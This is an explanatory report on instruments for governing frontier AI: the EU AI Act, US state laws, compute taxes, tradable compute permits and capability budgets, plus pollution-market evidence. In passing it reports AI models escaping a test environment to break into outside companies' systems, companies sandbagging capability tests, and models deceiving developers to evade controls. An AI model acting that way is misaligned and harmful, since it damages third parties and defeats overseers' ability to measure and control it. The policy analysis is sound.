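# Mandates, tradable compute permits and capability budgets for frontier AI

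## What is being regulated, and with which instruments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A government that wants to limit the dangers of these models has several instruments. It can impose a mandate, which is a rule that every covered company must obey, such as a requirement to test a model before releasing it. It can put a price on computing power, which frontier models use in enormous amounts, or fix the total and let companies trade shares of it. Or it can limit how much more capable the models may become in a given period.

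Only mandates are in force, mainly the European Union's AI Act and a few US state laws. Taxes on computing power, tradable permits and limits on capability exist for frontier AI only as proposals and economic models. The evidence on them therefore comes from pollution markets, economic theory and scenarios with assumed numbers.

### Making and running a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first design the network and gather data, much of it text from the internet. They then train the network on thousands of specialised chips, which run the data through it, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. This process repeats for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further on narrower material. They may show it good answers to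 imitate, or let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed.

Running a trained model is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the model, but a company may run a great many copies at once. Companies also use their models internally to write code and run experiments for the next model. A rule that applies only at public release does not cover this internal use.

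Compute is the computing work behind all of this, and the chips that supply it. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as a multiplication. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed. For training, what matters is the total.) For a network that uses all its weights on every fragment of text, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments in the training data

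Training a network of 500 billion weights on 33 trillion word fragments thus takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

AI development depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest of these for a government to regulate. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they draw so much power, their owners can deny users access, the amount of computation can be measured, and a small number of firms dominate chip manufacture. Sastry and colleagues also noted that measuring compute misses improvements in algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips, and the danger that a small specialised model can pose with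 very little compute.

### Costs that fall on other people

Economists use the word externality for a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides to incur it. A clear case occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models with reduced safeguards. The models broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used AI platform. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production systems that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). A second outside company, Modal Labs, also suffered a break-in, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI bore some of the cost itself, because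 it paused training afterwards, but it found no effect on its own customer data, products or services.

Suppose a stricter test environment would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $50 million of expected damage, of which $5 million would fall on the developer. Building it would gain society $40 million but lose the developer $5 million, so the developer has no financial reason to build it. Lawsuits can make the developer bear more of the damage, but only up to what it can pay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but if it were even roughly right, few companies could pay for the damage.

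Competition is a separate problem that would remain even if every developer were conscientious. A company that slows down to work on safety is the only one to lose customers and standing, while everyone shares any safety benefit. If its rivals press on, the dangerous model may arrive almost as soon anyway. So each company can sincerely prefer that all of them slow down, yet still race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios applied to the AI companies.

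### The calls for pacing in 2026

Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given capability. It became a mainstream demand within about two months. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down to exist before anyone needed them, but did not ask for a pause, as Business Standard noted in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on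 frontier AI called the summer's incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress now, but not a halt. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wanted democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

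The law firm Holland & Knight warned that a court could treat an agreement among AI companies to slow development as a restriction of output, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need a government to order it or exempt them, and the government then has to decide exactly what to order.

### Two companies, four instruments

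Suppose a country has two frontier companies, Alder and Birch. The companies and all the figures that follow are invented. Each company plans to use five units of training compute next year, where one unit is 10²⁶ FLOP. The government thinks a total of ten units is too dangerous and wants six. Giving up compute reduces each company's profit, and each further unit costs more than the last. Birch has customers waiting for a new model, so it loses more than Alder from the same cut.

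| Unit given up | Alder's lost profit | Birch's lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $50 million | $150 million |
| 2nd | $100 million | $300 million |
| 3rd | $150 million | $450 million |
| 4th | $200 million | $600 million |

Under a mandate, the government orders both companies to train with no more than three units, so each gives up two. Alder loses $150 million and Birch loses $450 million, for a total of $600 million. The government could instead order both companies to write a safety plan, test their models and report accidents. Either order is a mandate because neither company can pay the other to carry out its share of the duty. Governments can also direct orders at individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went out of service for several weeks so that the company could comply with US export controls.

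A tax lets each company decide how many units to give up. If the tax is $180 million per unit, a company will give up any unit that earns it less than that. Alder gives up three and Birch one, which brings the total down to six, and the lost profit is $450 million instead of $600 million. The companies also pay $1,080 million in tax, but that money is transferred to the government, not lost like the forgone profit. However, the government has to guess the right rate. If every figure in the table were twice as high, Alder would give up only one unit under the same tax and Birch none, so the companies would train with nine units instead of six.

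A tradable compute permit is a right to use a set amount of compute, and the total number of permits is fixed. In this example, the government creates six permits, each for one unit, and gives three to each company. Birch would lose $300 million by giving up a second unit, while Alder would lose only $150 million by giving up a third. Both gain from a sale at any price between those figures, so Birch buys one permit from Alder. Alder then trains with two units and Birch with four, as under the tax, and the loss is the same $450 million. If the table's figures doubled, the price of a permit would rise but the total would stay at six. The example assumes that Alder is willing to sell. With so few companies in the industry, there is a real possibility that it would keep the permit to hold back a rival.

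Under a capability budget, the government limits gains in what models can do instead of the compute used to train them. Suppose each company's best model scores 100 on a standard set of tests today, and neither company may gain more than 12 points in a year. Alder reaches the limit with four units of compute, and Birch, which has better algorithms, reaches it with three. If Birch's engineers then find a method that gets the same capability from half the compute, Birch has to stop at one and a half units, whereas the three-unit mandate would let it use all three and obtain what used to take six. However, Birch can plan its compute in advance but learns the model's score only by testing, and by then the model may already be over the limit.

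"Capability budget" has no settled meaning. Here it covers any limit on how much AI capability a company or country may add, or how much capability research it may do, in a given period. This includes rules that restrict research without measuring any model's capability. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes two such rules. One would require companies to use at least a set share of their compute, for example 70%, to serve outside customers, which leaves less for research. The other would bar companies from using a model in AI research until some months after it finished training, perhaps nine.

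### Inputs, conduct, capability and outcomes

A rule's target and its instrument are separate choices. Alder and Birch could face a tax on compute, a tax on capability, or tradable rights to capability gains. The AI Futures Project sorted pacing proposals by target and instrument. The targets it lists include chip supply, the use of AI in research, public releases and human researchers. The instruments include minimum and maximum shares, absolute limits, taxes, subsidies, prohibitions and requirements.

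Rules on inputs cover what goes into a model, above all compute, while rules on conduct cover what the company does, including whether it tests, publishes, reports, or lets evaluators in. Many schemes combine the two by setting an amount of training compute above which conduct rules apply. This compute threshold is a proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate over time. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed eventually moving from compute thresholds to capability thresholds, arguing that dangerous models will probably need less and less compute. Holland & Knight described how agreed capability checkpoints might work. For example, a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment certifications before the company developed it further or deployed it.

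Rules on outcomes deal with harm itself, as when a court makes a developer pay for an accident. Compensation is no use after an irreversible catastrophe, so some proposals use an estimate of future harm instead. The AI Futures Project suggested, as an example, that outside assessors should keep each company's existential risk below 1% per month. It regards compute shares and capability scores as imperfect proxies for that risk. It also concedes that the estimate is a matter of judgement, which leaves a risk rule more open to pressure from companies and abuse by a hostile government. A FLOP count is much harder to dispute, but it is less directly related to the harms the public fears.

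### Three yardsticks

Cost-effectiveness means reaching a given level of safety at the lowest total cost. In the example, the tax and the permits each cost $150 million less than the uniform mandate because they leave most of the cutting to Alder, which can do it cheaply. The saving depends on the difference between the companies, and trade would have saved nothing if their columns in the table had been identical.

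Enforcing a rule means catching companies that break it and making them stop. To check compute, an inspector needs to know what chips a company has and how it has used them. To check a capability budget, the inspector has to test unreleased models, and the company has a motive to make them perform badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project thought auditors with deep access to the company could probably detect such sandbagging. Every instrument can also suffer from leakage, in which the activity moves to places or forms the rule does not cover. If Alder can rent chips in a country with no limit, the six units at home do little to constrain it.

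The remaining criterion is whether safety can be measured in one unit. Carbon trading has such a unit, because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. A unit of compute may not carry the same risk at every company. Suppose each unit of Birch's training carries three times the risk of a unit of Alder's, perhaps because Birch trains its models to find security holes. With three units each, total risk is 3 + 9 = 12. After Birch buys a permit for one unit from Alder, it is 2 + 12 = 14. The trade has saved $150 million but raised the risk by a sixth, while total FLOP has stayed at the level the government set. A risk weight, a multiplier that makes a riskier run use up more permits, could correct for this if someone can work out that Birch's weight should be three. A mandate doesn't need that number, because the companies don't trade. But without it, a government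 can't tell which of its mandates provides the most safety per dollar.

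## Mandatory rules in force: the EU AI Act and US state laws

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive mandate that frontier developers face. Much of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the European market is a "provider" and has some basic duties. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have several more, and these are the EU's rules for frontier AI.

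### Which models the EU covers

The main test is training compute. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is a tenth of one unit in the Alder and Birch example, so both companies would be far above it.

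"High impact" capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to the definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu prints alongside the Act. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the models in this category may change with the state of the art, and that only a handful of companies made such models at the time. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as cheaper chips let even models well behind the frontier pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the threshold as under review.

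A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, partly settles which computing counts toward the threshold. In the copy on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the total includes all computing meant to improve the model before deployment, such as the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that another model writes). So a company that uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training and another 3 × 10²⁴ for synthetic data is over the threshold. Under another recital in the same copy, the provider must notify the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that it will. Since companies plan large training runs well ahead, the AI Office can learn of a model before training ends.

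A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, although over the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model under the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It then considers a longer list of criteria, including the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The FLOP count is therefore an easy-to-apply first filter, supplemented by human judgement. This makes the rule harder to evade, but a company whose model is just under the threshold can't be sure it won't be designated.

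### Four duties and a voluntary code

All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The extra duties concern systemic risk. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale through the products built on them, and has a significant impact on the EU market, for example by harming public health, safety, security or fundamental rights.

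Article 55 imposes four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". And it must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*.

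The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail that words such as "adequate" leave open. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories also accept deadlines for a first incident report, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. They have five days to report a cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

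Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties are mandatory, so a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Signing also helps because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical level of acceptable risk. Each signatory writes its own criteria for when a risk is too high to proceed, and the AI Office then judges whether those criteria are good enough. Companies with the same legal duties can therefore do rather different things to meet them.

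### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Enforcement normally starts with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and the provider must give it access. The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

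Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure only matters for companies with turnover below €500 million. A provider with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke one of its duties, refused or falsified information, ignored a measure the Commission requested, or denied access for an evaluation. Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

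The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.) One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

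The summer's break-ins soon became the first hard case. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the Commission confirmed in October that it had asked both companies for information, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later reported, from unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has so far used its new powers to request information but has not announced a fine under them.

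A fine for the break-ins would raise a legal question because they happened during testing. The Act exempts research and testing before release, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers conclude it does not cover a model still under test. A Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during the test phase, but would apply if the model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the rules would apply only after the company's precautions had failed. Bloomberg's sources described a broader theory, in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The word "development" in Article 55 gives that theory some support. If courts reject it, the EU's duties will do little to constrain developers during internal testing,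 when they understand a frontier model least.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue.

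A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Any developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments in it. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This covers more of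 a developer's internal use than the EU's rules do on the narrow reading.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Most of the listed events involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is at least doubtful that the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, would have required a report.

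New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsors and the governor agreed to bring it close to the California law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and a similar published framework. But incident reports are due within 72 hours, and large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Law | Who owes the fullest duties | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
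|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with revenue over $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

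The American penalties are small next to the EU's. The developer in the earlier example would lose $5 million by building a stricter test environment. A single $1 million penalty for not building it, even if it were certain, would only reduce that loss to $4 million, so the developer still wouldn't build it. Both states also rely mainly on companies' own accounts of what they have done. False statements are illegal, but an official who reads a company's framework can't easily tell whether its engineers follow it.

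Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, addresses that weakness by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can compare the published framework with test records and staff interviews that readers outside the company never see. How well this works depends on the auditor having enough access and enough independence from the company paying for the audit.

The federal government has been less strict. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The external auditor goes beyond SB 53, which requires no independent audit. But the accord is voluntary and carries no penalty, so any signatory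 can stop complying when its promises become burdensome, which is when they matter most. A company could make its promises legally enforceable by writing them into the framework it publishes under SB 53, because California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework.

### What the duties cost

No official figure exists for what the EU or state duties cost a frontier developer. The only official estimates cover a different part of the AI Act, the requirements for high-risk systems, which are AI systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission put the cost of meeting those requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of 5 to 9% of the system's value. The Commission made this estimate before lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models,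 and the percentages can't sensibly be applied to a model that cost hundreds of millions of euros to train.

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a framework, a security team and a set of dangerous-capability tests cost about the same however many customers the model has. Suppose compliance takes 100 people at $500,000 each, or $50 million a year. That is 5% of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research and development, but 0.25% for one that spends $20 billion. The revenue threshold in California and New York spares smaller companies most of this cost.

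Delay may cost a company more than compliance staff. If Birch's new model would earn $100 million a month in profit, two extra weeks of testing would cost the company about $50 million, as much as its entire compliance team. An estimate based on paperwork and salaries would leave out this cost, along with possible savings, because a company that finds a security hole before release avoids an expensive repair later.

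### What a mandate can do that a price cannot

A tax of $180 million on each unit of compute gives Alder a strong reason to train with fewer units, but no reason to guard its weights, test for biological risks or report accidents. Each of those would need its own price, and a price has to be charged per unit of something. Incident reporting has no natural unit, and taxing companies for each accident they report would encourage them to keep quiet. A mandate can require all three measures at once, as Article 55 does in four short clauses.

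The second advantage of a mandate is that it can stop an activity altogether. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). A tax would have let anyone willing to pay continue. The same reasoning would apply to a model that could help an amateur cause an epidemic. If the harm is irreversible and larger than any company's assets, no payment in advance makes the activity acceptable. But none of the EU's general-purpose duties or the state rules described here bans a specific capability in frontier models. The closest equivalent is the Commission's power to take a particular model off the EU market.

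Even a prohibition works partly like a price if the only sanction is a fine. A company that expects to earn $100 million from a violation and pay a $1 million fine may treat the fine as a fee. A prohibition differs from a price when authorities can order the company to stop and keep increasing the pressure until it does.

The disadvantage of conduct duties is that they can waste money, though in a different way from the uniform limit on Alder and Birch, which cost $150 million more than a tax or permits would have. Suppose a full set of biological tests costs $5 million at each company. Birch's model is highly capable in biology, so testing it prevents $40 million of expected damage. Alder's model does little besides write software, so testing it prevents only $1 million. Requiring both companies to test gives society a net gain of $35 million at Birch and a net loss of $4 million at Alder.

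Trading would not fix this second kind of waste. Alder can give up compute on Birch's behalf because a unit withheld by either counts the same, but a test of Alder's model provides no information about Birch's. A duty that depends on the risk does help. The EU's duty to assess and mitigate works roughly this way, since Alder could document that its model knows little biology and put its effort elsewhere. The AI Office then has to check that the document is true, so this flexible duty wastes less money than the simple rule it replaced but takes more expertise to enforce.

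### Covering companies instead of models

The EU bases coverage on the model, while California and New York combine a model threshold with the size of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that a frontier law should base coverage entirely on the company's characteristics. As an illustration, they suggested covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would be accountable for all its risky frontier activities, including those unrelated to a particular model.

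Their case against model thresholds began with SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP that also cost at least $100 million in compute. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. At about the same time OpenAI released o1, which used reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering and owed much of its ability to computing spent while it ran. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. (The next section but one takes up how well compute tracks capability.)

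They also showed that training compute is hard to define. A rule has to specify whether repeated work counts twice when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all later computing counts as training if a model keeps learning after release. It also has to specify whether the law covers a new model trained below the threshold using a better design that a covered model invented. The EU's recital settles one of their questions by including synthetic data, but each answer makes the rule more complicated. Different states can also give different answers, and companies have a reason to keep their training just under the threshold.

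Ball and Ramakrishnan argued against using dangerous capabilities as the trigger because it would give companies a reason not to look for them. A developer that tested thoroughly and found a hazard would come under the law, while a careless one would avoid regulation. Dangerous properties may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. A frontier law is meant largely to find out what the hazards are, so it is odd to make coverage depend on already knowing them.

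Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal the design of a new training algorithm, or hire a saboteur. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Or it might have a very capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weak model that has it, so that the hazard appears only when someone connects the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight when something goes wrong inside the firm. Drugs, by contrast, don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

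Their approach could make disclosure rules easier to apply. A rule that requires a report for every "new model" has to specify whether a slightly retrained model counts as new. A covered company could instead report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running, with an extra report before an especially risky decision. The rule would then not need to define where one model ends and the next begins. The legal argument over Hugging Face suggests a similar benefit. If OpenAI owed its duties as a company from the start of its research, a regulator could ask about the test environment without first establishing whether the models had reached the market.

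Companies could try to escape company-based rules by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answered that courts and regulators already handle this elsewhere, for example with tests of common control in banking, and that evasion would be easy to spot in an industry with five to ten US frontier firms. They conceded that company-based rules would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to companies spending far less than $1 billion, and that strict limits on possessing powerful models might threaten personal liberty. They recommended investing heavily in protecting infrastructure, but had no very good answer to how the law should govern the many models behind the frontier.

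A spending trigger has a serious weakness if each level of capability gets cheaper every year. It covers today's leaders, who are likely to reach the most dangerous capabilities first, but misses a company that reproduces those capabilities for a tenth of the price two years later. A compute threshold may miss that company too, because better algorithms would let it use less computing. SB 53 is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan called a sensible intermediate step, since training one large enough model triggers duties that cover the company's conduct as a whole. Their argument is strongest on what the duties should cover, and a legislature could accept that part while keeping a compute threshold as one way to decide which companies are covered.

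Ball and Ramakrishnan also argued against making rules on AI use the main approach to frontier risks. Their example was a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses that use AI in decisions affecting access to jobs, loans and other services. A firm that posted a job advertisement on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm determines who sees it. Such a rule spreads the cost across very many firms, few of which could detect a hidden fault in a model they did not make.

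### A floor that lowers safety

Putting the duty on users may have another drawback. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a mathematical model in which a minimum safety standard makes the final product less safe. In it, one company, the generalist, develops a general-purpose AI model, and another, the specialist, adapts it for one purpose, such as medical screening. A regulator sets a safety floor for either company or both. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue, the generalist invests in the technology, and the specialist decides how much to add.

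In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. With the numerical values that Laufer and colleagues used, the profits are:

generalist's profit = generalist's share × final safety − (safety the generalist adds)²

specialist's profit = specialist's share × final safety − (safety the specialist adds)²

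If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds safety until the cost of adding a little more equals its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49. The product's safety is already 0.50, but the generalist can now stop investing because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist adds all 0.49 itself, so safety falls to 0.49. It receives 0.245 in revenue and pays 0.2401 in costs, leaving 0.0049, barely enough to stay in business. The generalist pays nothing and earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875. Laufer and colleagues' own worked case uses the same floor but lets the two companies bargain over the split, and it also ends at 0.49.

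A weaker floor can reduce safety by much more than 0.01. At 0.38, with the equal split, the generalist earns 0.19 by investing nothing, still slightly more than 0.1875, and safety drops by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist does better by ignoring the floor, and safety returns to 0.50. A floor is therefore harmful when it is high enough to guarantee the generalist an acceptable product but lower than the safety level the companies would have chosen without it. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, such a floor exists for every revenue split except one in which a single company takes all the revenue.

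Binding both companies has the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than with no regulation. The companies could not achieve this through a private promise, because once the generalist had invested its 0.5, the specialist would maximise its own profit by stopping at 0.75, leaving the generalist with 0.125. The generalist can foresee this, so it would not make the investment. Regulation lets each company rely on the other, which gives a selfish developer a reason to ask for rules that bind it.

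Laufer and colleagues also ran 49,686 simulated games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. The safety floor again backfired when it was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist. The rules that benefited both companies placed roughly equal demands on them.

How much of this applies to frontier AI depends on three assumptions. The first is that the two companies' contributions to safety add up, so a specialist can always repair what the generalist neglected. But if a model has learned to deceive its users, a hospital that buys it probably can't repair that at any price, and a safety floor placed on the hospital would then drive the hospital out of the market instead of producing a slightly worse product. The second is that the regulator can measure safety exactly and enforce the floor perfectly. The third is that both companies care about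 safety only because customers pay for it, which leaves out the harm to strangers that motivates most frontier rules.

With those limits, the result suggests a risk in laws like HB 1709, which place much of the burden on businesses that use AI. A developer may try less hard to avoid mistakes if such a law makes it confident that somebody downstream must catch them. This particular mechanism does not undermine Article 55 or SB 53, because they place their main duties on the company that makes the model.

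The theorem also doesn't show that exempting small developers would backfire. Alder and Birch compete for customers and share no revenue, so neither can leave its safety work for the other to finish. If a law bound only Birch, customers might move to Alder because its models arrived sooner or refused fewer requests. The size of this leakage would depend on how easily customers can switch and how much safety they are willing to give up. The theorem's model has only one generalist, so it can't be used to estimate either factor.

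## What pollution permit markets achieved

The Alder and Birch example, in which trading saved $150 million compared with a uniform limit, used invented figures. The real evidence comes from air pollution, where governments have run several cap-and-trade programmes since the 1990s. These programmes set a cap on total pollution and let polluters trade permits within it. Economists have tried to work out how much the programmes saved and where the pollution ended up.

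### Why trading cuts costs

Suppose a paper mill and a steelworks each emit 100 units of a pollutant, and the government wants to cut their combined emissions from 200 units to 100. Each plant's marginal cost, the cost of cutting one more unit, rises as it cuts more. The mill's marginal cost is q dollars once it has cut q units, so its 50th unit costs $50. The steelworks' marginal cost is 3q dollars, so its 50th unit costs $150.

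If each plant has to cut 50 units, the mill pays an average of $25 per unit and the steelworks $75, for a total of $5,000. But the last unit costs the steelworks $150 and the mill only $50. If the mill cut one more unit and the steelworks one fewer, pollution would stay the same and the total cost would fall by almost $100. Each further swap saves less, until the mill is cutting 75 units and the steelworks 25. At that point the last unit costs $75 at both plants, so another swap would save nothing.

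| | Equal cuts | Cost | Cuts after trading | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper mill | 50 | $1,250 | 75 | $2,812.50 |
| Steelworks | 50 | $3,750 | 25 | $937.50 |
| Total | 100 | $5,000 | 100 | $3,750 |

Permits can bring this about without anyone ordering it. The government issues 100 of them, 50 to each plant. The steelworks would pay up to $150 for a permit to avoid cleaning up its most expensive unit, and the mill would sell one for a little over $50. They trade until 25 permits have changed hands and the price has settled at $75. The steelworks pays the mill $1,875 and avoids $2,812.50 in cleaning costs, so it gains $937.50. The mill spends an extra $1,562.50 on cleaning and gains $312.50. If the government had given all the permits to one plant, or auctioned them, the price and the cuts would have been the same, and only the division of the money would have changed.

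Economists worked out this theory in the 1960s and early 1970s. Its main attraction, as Meng and Thivierge (2022) explained in *Do environmental markets improve allocative efficiency?*, is that the regulator doesn't need to know each firm's cleanup costs. A regulator who did know them could order the mill to cut 75 units and the steelworks 25. But the savings are hard to prove afterwards, because researchers usually can't observe firms' costs either and have to infer them from what the firms did.

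### When a trade does harm

The $1,250 saving counts only cleanup costs. The trade also moves 25 units of pollution from the mill to the steelworks, where each unit may do more damage, perhaps because the steelworks is in a city. The saving is $50 per unit moved, so if each unit does over $50 more damage at the steelworks than at the mill, society loses from the trade even though both firms profit.

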